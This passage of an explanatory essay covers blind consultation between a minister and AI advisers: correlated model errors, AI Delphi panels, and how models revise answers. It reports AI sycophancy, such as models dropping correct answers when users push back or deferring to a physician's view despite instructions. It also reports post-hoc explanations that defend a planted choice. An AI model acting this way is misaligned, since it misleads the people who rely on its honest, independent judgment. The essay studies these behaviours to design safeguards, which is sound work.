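Larger studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models from a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if each had picked at random among three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

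Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. The formula for the effective number of independent estimates then gives

m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

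Ambiguous items, on which the models may have had good reasons to disagree with most people, don't fully explain the low effective number. It was only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two replies and the right choice is known. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options or making the models' answers more random barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

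More recent models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of replies.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
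| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from different companies did not reduce the correlation between their errors. The mean error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Asking the five small models a second time, in a different format, made ten judges but raised the effective number of judges only from 2.77 to 3.75.

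The panel with the lowest effective number was also the most accurate, because its members made few errors, shared or otherwise. Adding eight weaker judges made it more independent but slightly less accurate. On a second set of questions, about which replies were safer, the same three models averaged only 71%, and the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Mixing in weaker models therefore seems worthwhile only when the strongest ones aren't much more accurate.

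Shared errors make a second AI's agreement worth much less to the minister. Suppose two AIs are each right 80% of the time, neither knows her view, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both are right in 73% of cases and both wrong in 13%, so two yeses have a likelihood ratio of 5.6, compared with 16 if their errors were independent. One yes raises her confidence in an on-time opening from 60% to 86%. A second raises it to 89%, compared with 96% if the errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation on judgments about replies, so it could be quite different for railway forecasts.

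### A Delphi panel of AIs

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels in which one model plays five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The personas follow the Delphi procedure, and an AI mediator summarises their estimates and reasons between rounds.

To test the panels, Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panels to estimate it from other agents' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while simple averages of the other agents' results missed by 12.3 to 20.0. The panels' estimates were good, but they answered only once, so the feedback played no part. The test also compared the panels only with these averages, not with a single run of the same model.

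The comparisons with human panels did use two rounds. Murray and colleagues had asked two panels of experts how likely an attacker was to develop malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability. On average, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 points and the Opus panel's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

The AI panels matched human experts less closely on quantities without an obvious ceiling. In a ransomware study led by Steve Barrett, experts estimated how many groups would carry out attacks if they had a very capable AI. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus's was 175. Both AI panels estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the median of the experts Bamber and colleagues consulted. None of these questions has a known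 answer, so the comparisons show how closely the AI estimates match those of human experts, not which estimates are right.

The personas added little variety. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. On the malware questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panels' estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. If the minister asks one model to answer as an engineer, an accountant and a contractor, she will probably get three similar estimates.

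One question shows how a second round can make an answer worse. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. The question was meant to cover only the victims who pay, but it was ambiguous. Four of the five Opus personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the fifth started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. The fifth persona then called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000.

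A GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate, explaining that the others had probably included victims who paid nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. The researchers could find the mistake because they had kept the first estimates and the models' reasoning. They advise treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

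Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a larger simulated panel to put probabilities on the doubts about a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They divided 40 roles among 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. After each round, the researchers gave the copies the panel's statistics and the individual answers.

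Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters. But the panel gave less extreme probabilities, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without separating the events that happen from those that don't. They also didn't compare the panel with a single copy of the model, so its 50 members may have added nothing.

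Their weighting rule is also questionable. It gave more influence to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. Dalkey found that holdouts were often more accurate than swingers, but his panelists were people who knew different things. Fifty copies of one model have the same knowledge, so a copy that changes its answer less may just have started closer to the average.

### Hiding which model said what

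The Opus persona that gave up its ransom estimate shows that a model can conform to other answers even when they are anonymous. Both AI panels mentioned the group's view far more often than people did. About half of Opus's written reasons cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of those of the human experts. The human estimates converged too, so people may follow the group without mentioning it.

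*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) tests the effect of identity more directly. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Normally, the prompt labels each answer as the model's own or a peer's. The experiment compares this with a version that shows the same answers without the labels. This is close to the missing experiment on anonymity in Delphi.

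With the labels, models across several tasks mostly showed a bias towards their peers' answers. Removing the labels brought the bias close to zero, and models abandoned correct answers less often. But debates without labels may not reach better final answers, since a model that defers less to its peers may also miss some of their corrections.

But the labels only distinguish a model's own answer from its peers', so the experiment doesn't test deference to rank or expertise. Even without labels, the models give their second answers after seeing their peers' answers. If the minister wants several first estimates, she has to collect them before any model sees another's.

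### How people read a panel that agrees

Even if the minister knows that the AIs share sources, she may not discount their agreement enough. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles that each cited a different expert, a second read four positive articles that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one positive article. Every group also read one negative article.

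On a scale from 0 to 100, those who read about four positive experts were 15 points more confident of improvement than the third group. Those who read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident, so repetition raised confidence almost as much as independent support did. Most readers in the repetition group had noticed the repeated name. The result was much the same when the articles were student essays, so it probably doesn't depend on readers assuming that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials.

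In a further experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether articles were more believable when they cited different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources. For them, four experts added 20 points and one repeated expert added 14, a difference that could have been due to chance. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a partial discount for the repeated expert.

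People did discount repetition when the claim was that a bear had appeared at a school. Four witnesses added 23 points, while four reports of one witness's account added only 4. A railway forecast is more like an economic forecast than a bear sighting. The minister is also worse off than these readers in one respect, because the articles named the repeated expert, while three AIs' answers may not show that the AIs learned from the same material.

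Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, directly studied advice from several AIs. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. After each prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AIs and then made a final prediction. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of tests, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Each was right in 70% of cases.

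Three advisers led to better final predictions than one on two of the three tasks, by about three or four percentage points. Five gave no further benefit. Among people who saw three advisers, agreement had a large effect, for example on the income task.

| Participant's first prediction | Advisers' majority | What the participant then did | All three agreed | One dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
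| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer | 21% | 60% |
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the right answer | 90% | 46% |

A dissenting adviser therefore protected people from bad advice but also made them ignore good advice. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous advisers were right more often than divided ones. The cases with and without dissent also differed in difficulty, so dissent may not explain the whole gap. But every participant had committed to a prediction before seeing any advice, and most of those who were right about someone's income still changed their answer when three advisers were wrong. The minister may do the same even if she writes down her own forecast first.

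## What should happen once both judgments are known?

Once the minister and the AI have each recorded a forecast, she has to use both to reach a decision. The evidence suggests that choosing a rule before she compares the forecasts, or asking a third person who has seen neither, works better than relying on her own discretion. If she asks the AI to reconsider, its second answer will depend partly on whether it can see its first.

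### An AI that can see its first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt gave another model's answer and its supposed accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, contradict it or give no answer. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either still in view or replaced with "xx". The same experiment couldn't be run on people, because they would remember their first answers.

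Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. It changed visible answers only after contrary advice. Judging from the averages, it still changed about 12% of hidden answers when the adviser offered nothing, because its answers vary with chance and with small changes in the prompt. Seeing its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it had learned nothing new.

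When the researchers replaced the model's answer to an easy question with the wrong one, the model usually corrected it, so it wasn't just copying. The effect also disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so it seems to hold on to an answer only when the prompt presents that answer as its own.

### How far it should have moved

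Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' changes in confidence with those that Bayes' rule prescribes. If *p* is a model's confidence in its first answer and *a* is the adviser's stated accuracy, contrary advice should lower that confidence to

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives the opposite answer, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own initial confidence.

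With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed that answer far too easily when given contrary advice. Advice from a source with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, but the model switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, that threshold rose to 92% and 96%. On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

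Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction in two other models. They couldn't measure it in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, because they had no access to its internal probabilities.

| Model | Visible answers changed after contrary advice | Hidden answers changed after contrary advice | Size of the shift relative to Bayes' rule, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.6 times |
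| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.4 times |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.4 times |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | Not measured |

Some of these changes were reasonable, since the advice was described as up to 100% accurate. GPT-4o followed contrary advice almost as often when its own answer was visible as when it was hidden. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, didn't follow the advice.

The minister can therefore keep the AI's first estimate for her own use without showing it to the AI when she asks for a revision. But hiding it won't necessarily improve the revision, because the unwarranted boost in confidence from seeing it had partly offset the AI's overreaction to disagreement. After contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B was about 30 points less confident than Bayes' rule implies when its first answer was hidden, and about 9 points more confident when it was visible. The larger Gemma model was 34 points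 underconfident with the answer hidden and almost exactly right with it visible.

The experiment also can't show which version makes an AI more accurate, because the adviser's stated accuracy was unrelated to how often its answers were right. Whichever version she uses, the minister should treat the revised answer as an exposed judgment and keep the first estimate as her independent evidence.

### Newer models, with the answer in view

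More recent studies give some evidence of how other models revise their answers, although the two closest to Kumaran's always left the first answer visible. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tested ten models on four-option questions. After the model answered, a user suggested a wrong option if the answer was correct and the right option if it was not. The experiment by Guo and colleagues used only wrong suggestions, so this study adds evidence on how models respond to correct ones.

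GPT-4o corrected 79.9% of its wrong answers but gave up 8.3% of its correct ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 99.8% but gave up 47.6%. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, accepted every suggestion, right or wrong. Eight of the ten models accepted correct suggestions more readily than wrong ones, but that isn't enough to make consulting the minister worthwhile.

Suppose again that the AI is right 80% of the time and the minister 60%, independently. Only the AI is right in 32% of cases, and only the minister is right in 12%. If the AI reconsiders after hearing her view, it becomes more accurate only if it accepts her correct suggestions at least 2.7 times as readily as her wrong ones. If it accepted them at the rates GPT-4o does, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 87%. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates, it would fall to 77%. These rates come from multiple-choice questions, so they are only a rough guide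 to railway forecasts.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with objections such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. The models apologised in a third of their replies, but 59% of those apologies came with an unchanged claim. The minister should therefore check whether the forecast has changed, however conciliatory the reply sounds. The objections contained no new evidence, and Alnasser and colleagues did not assess whether the models were right to keep or drop each claim, so a low rate of abandonment isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

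Models sometimes abandon their first beliefs when they receive actual evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models chose laboratory experiments and saw the results, and the first results seem to have replaced most of their earlier beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models judge court cases as evidence arrived. The models came close to Bayes' rule overall, but their conviction probabilities fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order should not have mattered. If the minister sends the AI several reasons to reconsider, their order may affect its answer.

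She should also be wary of reasons that the AI gives only after it has answered. In an experiment reported in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers picked a model's choice at random and placed it in the model's conversation history. The model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported whichever option had been picked. So even if the AI defends its first forecast fluently, the reasons it gives may have played no part in producing that forecast.

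### Pathologists with an AI at their side

The minister may also put too much weight on the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimates. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit.

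Researchers often measure the influence of advice as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the minister starts at 6 months, reads the AI's forecast of 12 and settles on 8, she has given the advice a weight of one third. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. In a regression on data from their own experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and more when time was short.

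Giving the two estimates nearly equal weight is about right if the judges are independent and equally accurate. The experts' estimates became more accurate on average with the AI's help, but there was a risk when the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the assisted judgments, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

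Some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, because an estimate near 25% can cross that threshold by chance, and nobody repeated the task unaided. Experts who were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less.

### Asking a second person instead of reconsidering

If people can't easily tell good AI advice from bad, it may be better not to ask them to. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

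Berger and colleagues compared the confirmation tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

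The difference arose in the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right answer when the person saw the AI's advice | Right answer from an independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped only when the AI was wrong. The table implies that the tiebreakers gained nearly 8 correct answers per 100 cases where the AI was right and lost just over 4 where it was wrong. Across all cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held, the tree would do worse than the usual arrangement whenever the AI was right less than about 53% of the time.

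Explaining the AI's answers didn't close the gap in most cases. Berger and colleagues examined 16 further conditions in which people saw explanations, and the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three were from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so they made poor tiebreakers.

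The tiebreaker's accuracy also matters. When the tiebreaker was among the most accurate third of participants, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the least accurate first judges and by 5.6 points for the most accurate. When the tiebreaker was among the least accurate third, the tree did slightly worse than AI advice, however accurate the first judge was. An organisation with only one very good engineer should therefore make her the tiebreaker rather than a first judge.

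The extra accuracy requires extra work, because the tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. This also makes the comparison less fair, since it compares one person with an AI to a procedure that sometimes uses two people. Some of the improvement may come from the second person rather than from keeping the judgments separate. Comparing the tree with two people who had both seen the AI's advice would help settle this.

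Berger and colleagues only simulated this procedure, by pairing judgments that people had already made alone. A real tiebreaker would know that two others had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess which answer was the AI's. The tasks all had two possible answers, and most of the AIs were specialised classifiers. Only one dataset used a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, whose judgments counted as correct in 52% of cases. The results support keeping the judgments separate, but they don't show how large the benefit would be for a minister consulting a current language model about a railway.

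### Four ways to reach a decision

The minister could combine the two forecasts by formula, ask a third judge, exchange views with the AI and take its second estimate, or read its answer and decide for herself. The table applies each method to the running example, in which she is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The last two rows use rates from Nee and Berger, so they are illustrations rather than predictions.

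| Method | What it assumes | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| A formula weighted by past accuracy | She knows how accurate each of them is | 80% |
| A third judge | The judge is accurate and hasn't seen either answer | 74% if the judge is as good as she is, 83% if as good as the AI |
| An exchange, then the AI's second estimate | The AI accepts her corrections much more readily than her mistakes | 77% to 87%, depending on the model |
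| Her discretion | She can tell when the AI is wrong | 68% |

A plain average suits numerical forecasts if the judges are about equally good. If their estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the average of the two is more accurate than the better judge's estimate as long as the worse judge's typical miss is less than √3 (about 1.7) times as large. If the minister typically misses by 6 months and the AI by 3, the average misses by about 3.4, so she would do better to use the AI's forecast alone. Giving the AI 80% of the weight would reduce the miss to 2.7 months. Setting such weights requires a record of both their past forecasts, and if she has only a few, equal weights may be safer.

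Nee and colleagues found something similar when they combined seven models. The most popular answer was right on 88.6% of questions, well below the best single model's 95.3%. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions raised accuracy to 96.2%, mostly because weak and strong models no longer counted equally.

Averaging probabilities also gives the more confident judge more influence, which is sensible only if that judge is well calibrated. If the minister says there is a 90% chance of an on-time opening and the AI says 20%, the average is 55%, which still favors an on-time opening because her forecast was further from 50%. Averaging can be too cautious as well. The minister's 60% and the AI's 80% average to 70%, whereas she got 86% earlier by combining them as separate evidence.

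Using a third judge as a tiebreaker removes the need for precise weights, but in the running example the tiebreaker has to be right at least 73% of the time before the procedure beats following the AI. Another AI would cost almost nothing. If it were also right 80% of the time and its errors were independent of the first AI's, the minister would be right about 83% of the time. With the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models, that figure would be about 81%.

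Of the four methods, only an exchange can correct a misunderstanding, such as two different readings of the word "open". Human experts have usually improved their estimates in a second round after discussion, but the AI experiments here mostly tested suggestions and objections given without reasons. So it is still uncertain how much an AI would gain from hearing why the minister disagrees. A change in the AI's estimate would at least be easier to judge if she sent it a document it hadn't seen than if she only told it that she expected an earlier date.

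The minister has the hardest task when she is free to decide how to weigh the two judgments. In Berger's data, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not very well. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that people relied too much on overconfident advisers and made too little use of the highly informative variation in an adviser's confidence from case to case. The minister could therefore rely too much on an overconfident AI and overlook when it is less sure of a particular forecast.

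Still, she may know something that neither forecast reflects, such as a strike announced that morning. That is a good reason to overrule a formula based on old forecasts, and one that somebody else can check. A general sense that the AI's forecast is too pessimistic is a much weaker reason, unless her past forecasts show that she has usually been right when she felt that way.

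## How would a blind consultation be run, and where would it fail?

In a full blind consultation, the minister and the AI each record an estimate before seeing the other's, and someone else keeps the record. Every step has a human precedent, and several have some support from experiments on AI, but a brief search found no trial of the whole procedure. The procedure is most vulnerable to the minister, who may be able to choose the question, rehearse it in private or withhold the answer.

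### The rail question from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an official at the national audit office, who doesn't report to the minister, runs the consultation. He first writes down the exact question: will a train carrying fare-paying passengers run on the new line by 1 December? He also writes down which AI system will answer and how he will use the answers. He will ask it five times, take the median answer, and average that with the minister's estimate. The minister agrees to promise parliament a December opening only if the average is at least 75%.

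She then records a 70% chance of an on-time opening and her reasons: the track is finished, test trains are running, and the contractor wrote to her last week promising weekend shifts. His letter isn't in the ministry's files yet.

A civil servant from another department, who doesn't know what the minister thinks, drafts the brief. It contains the question, the construction record and the delays on comparable lines. Before using the brief, the auditor gives it to a separate AI model and asks how likely it is that the sender expects an on-time opening. The model estimates 85% and points to the phrase "the few remaining works". The same model had estimated 60% when told only that a transport ministry was asking about one of its own lines, so the brief hints at what the sender expects. The drafter deletes "few", and the estimate falls to 62%.

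A single guess can expose a leak but can't rule one out, so the auditor would learn more from 40 briefs, half of them for ministers who expected delays. If the briefs gave the model no clue to the ministers' views, it would guess about 20 of the 40 correctly, and it would get 28 or more right by luck less than one time in a hundred.

The auditor now puts the brief to the chosen AI in five new sessions, with no memory of earlier ones. Each time, the AI lists its considerations, gives a probability, and names the new fact that would change that probability most. Its probabilities are 30%, 35%, 35%, 40% and 45%, with a median of 35%. The AI mentions in all five answers that the signalling has no safety certificate, and that comparable lines waited at least four months for theirs. The auditor stores all five answers with a time stamp, next to the minister's estimate.

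The auditor then shares the reasons before the numbers, because in Rowe and Wright's experiment, the panels that saw reasons without averages improved most. The minister reads about the certificate. The drafter adds the contractor's letter to the brief, and the auditor runs five more sessions. Both sides then give second estimates and explain any change.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Recorded reason for the change |
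|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | 70% | 55% | She hadn't known how long certification takes |
| AI, median of five runs | 35% | 45% | Weekend shifts could save about three weeks |
| Average | 52.5% | 50% | |

The average is well below 75%, so the minister doesn't promise December. The average barely changed during the exchange, and she would have made the same decision without it. But she now knows that the certificate matters most, and she can ask the regulator about it.

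The contractor's letter hints at her opinion, so the AI's second estimate is no longer blind, and the auditor keeps the first one separate. He also has to decide in advance whether the AI will see its first estimate when it revises, because that affects how much models change their answers.

### Where the steps come from

The closest written procedure to a blind consultation comes from accounting. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose software that hides an AI's output until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. The software then shows the AI's answer with its sources, and lists any missing information and the conditions that would change the answer. The accountant notes any disagreement with the AI and any evidence that either of them overlooked, then signs a final conclusion.

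Huang and colleagues built a checker that rejects any record whose steps are out of order. They haven't tested whether accountants reach better judgments with this protocol, and they warn that someone who starts with a wrong estimate may cling to it. The protocol is mainly meant to protect the accountant from the AI's influence, but a blind consultation must also protect the AI from the minister's influence.

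AI research has a precedent for recording a belief before any persuasion starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judge answers a standard prompt before reading any arguments, says which of two statements is correct, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.

| Step | Human precedent | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The minister records her estimate first | Delphi and IDEA | One arm of a medical trial, described below |
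| Someone else drafts a neutral brief | Robertson's intermediary between litigant and expert | Turning assertions into questions reduced sycophancy; its effect on accuracy is untested |
| A separate model guesses her view | Drug trials that ask patients to guess which treatment they received | None found; an analogy |
| A new session answers without her view | Blinded experts | Many comparisons of answers with and without a user's view |
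| Considerations come before the probability | Silent writing in the nominal group technique | None found on whether this order improves forecasts |
| The auditor fixes the number of runs and keeps them all | Preregistration of experiments | A related method, tested on text-labelling tasks |
| Both sides exchange reasons and estimate again | Delphi with written reasons, and IDEA | Mostly objections and suggestions without reasons |
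| Both sides explain every change | Linear sequential unmasking in forensic science | Proposed for accounting but untested |

### The nearest thing to a trial

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, physicians answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. It then compared the two assessments, and the physician could revise. In the other group, physicians pasted in only the case and could use the AI from the start.

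Physicians scored 75% on their own, 82% after the AI's second opinion, and 85% when they used the AI from the start. The difference between the last two could have been due to chance. The AI alone scored 87%, so working with it was not clearly better than taking its answer. The trial had no group that revised its answers without an AI, so some of the improvement from 75% to 82% may have come from physicians reconsidering their answers.

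Seeing the physician's answers influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to work independently. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI had seen the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had seen only the case, in 3% of cases its list included all three diagnoses given by a physician in the other group. The researchers chose this comparison only after reading the transcripts, but the gap is very large.

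In each group, only the side that answered first was blind. The AI was given the answers of the physicians who went first, and the physicians in the other group could read the AI's answer before forming their own. If the first group had sent the AI the case in one message and their own answers in a second, both first estimates would have been blind. A trial that added this version would test most of the procedure.

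The trial also shows why someone should enforce the order of steps. Six physicians did not always follow the instructions, for example by not starting a new conversation. In 10% of the second-opinion cases, the AI left out the comparison it was supposed to give.

### When the minister knows something the AI needs

In the invented run, the AI's first estimate was too low because the contractor's letter wasn't in the file. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much missing information can reduce a model's accuracy. They gave 8 models, in 21 configurations, 61 difficult published cases, first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Reasoning from a simulated clinician who had missed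 the correct diagnosis lowered it by 5.4 points.

On those averages, showing the AI a clinician's reasoning would help on balance if the reasoning was of the expert kind more than about 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence against blinding than it seems, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score just by copying the list. Lopez and colleagues say it is difficult to separate copying from better reasoning. The averages also combine models that responded very differently. Misleading reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points and had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's.

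The best remedy is to give the AI the minister's information after it has made its first estimate, preferably as documents. If she has to pass on a judgment, she should say how unsure she is. Lopez and colleagues found that explicit signals of a clinician's uncertainty restored the accuracy that three recent models had lost to misleading reasoning, while keeping the benefits of expert reasoning.

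She should also list what she knows before reading the AI's reasons. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes the danger in its title. After reading a fluent account of signalling certificates, a minister might forget to mention the weekend shifts.

A determined minister can still hold back an awkward fact. If the contractor had privately warned her of a strike, she could leave the warning out, and the AI would give a sincere estimate that was too optimistic. An auditor can't force her to reveal what only she knows, but he can have her sign a dated statement that she has disclosed everything relevant. If the warning later comes to light, the statement will show that she concealed it.

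### When the minister picks the question or the drafter

A question can favour one answer even when the asker states no opinion. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses had been slow to adopt AI, as UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025) reports. The question presupposes that they had been slow, so an AI can answer it without considering whether that is true.

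The transport minister could do the same more subtly by asking whether the line "can" open by December, since almost any line can if enough goes right. A drafter friendly to her could have the same effect by choosing which comparable lines to include in the brief. The best remedy for both problems is to stop the minister from choosing the wording or the drafter. The audit office could use one wording for every transport project and draw the drafter at random from several departments. It could also let the opposition's transport spokesman add one document to the brief.

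The choice of AI also matters. Robertson points out in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that lawyers often know an expert's leanings from past cases and publications, so they can pick a favourable expert at the first attempt instead of asking ten. He cites a study of physicians who frequently testified about birth injuries, in which only 21% came close to dividing their cases evenly between the two sides. A minister whose staff have noticed that one AI is usually optimistic about building projects could likewise choose it and run it only once. Robertson proposes that an intermediary choose experts at random from a list of competent people, and the auditor could choose AI systems the same way.

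She could still avoid an awkward question. If she fears what the AI will say about December, she can ask it to assess the project's cost instead. The audit office can prevent this only if consultations start automatically, for example six months before any line is due to open.

### When the minister asks until she gets a yes

Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, uses the term "expert mining" for hiring several experts and presenting only the most helpful one. He compares it to repeating a soil test. If the test misses contamination 25% of the time, ten tests of contaminated soil give a 94% chance of at least one clean result.

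The same arithmetic applies to the minister. Suppose each answer from the AI is right 80% of the time and, given the true outcome, independent of the others. She asks up to *k* times, stops at the first "yes, on time", and shows parliament only that answer. The likelihood ratio of the yes is

L = (1 − 0.2ᵏ) / (1 − 0.8ᵏ)

| Times she is willing to ask | Chance of getting a yes if the line will be late | Likelihood ratio of the yes | Chance of an on-time opening, starting from 60% |
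|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 86% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 63% |

If she is willing to ask up to five times to get a yes, that yes provides about as little evidence as one from an AI that echoes her in half of all cases, even if the AI she asks is blind and honest. Repeated runs of one model share errors, so asking again would change the answer less often than assumed in the table, but she can also change the wording or the model.

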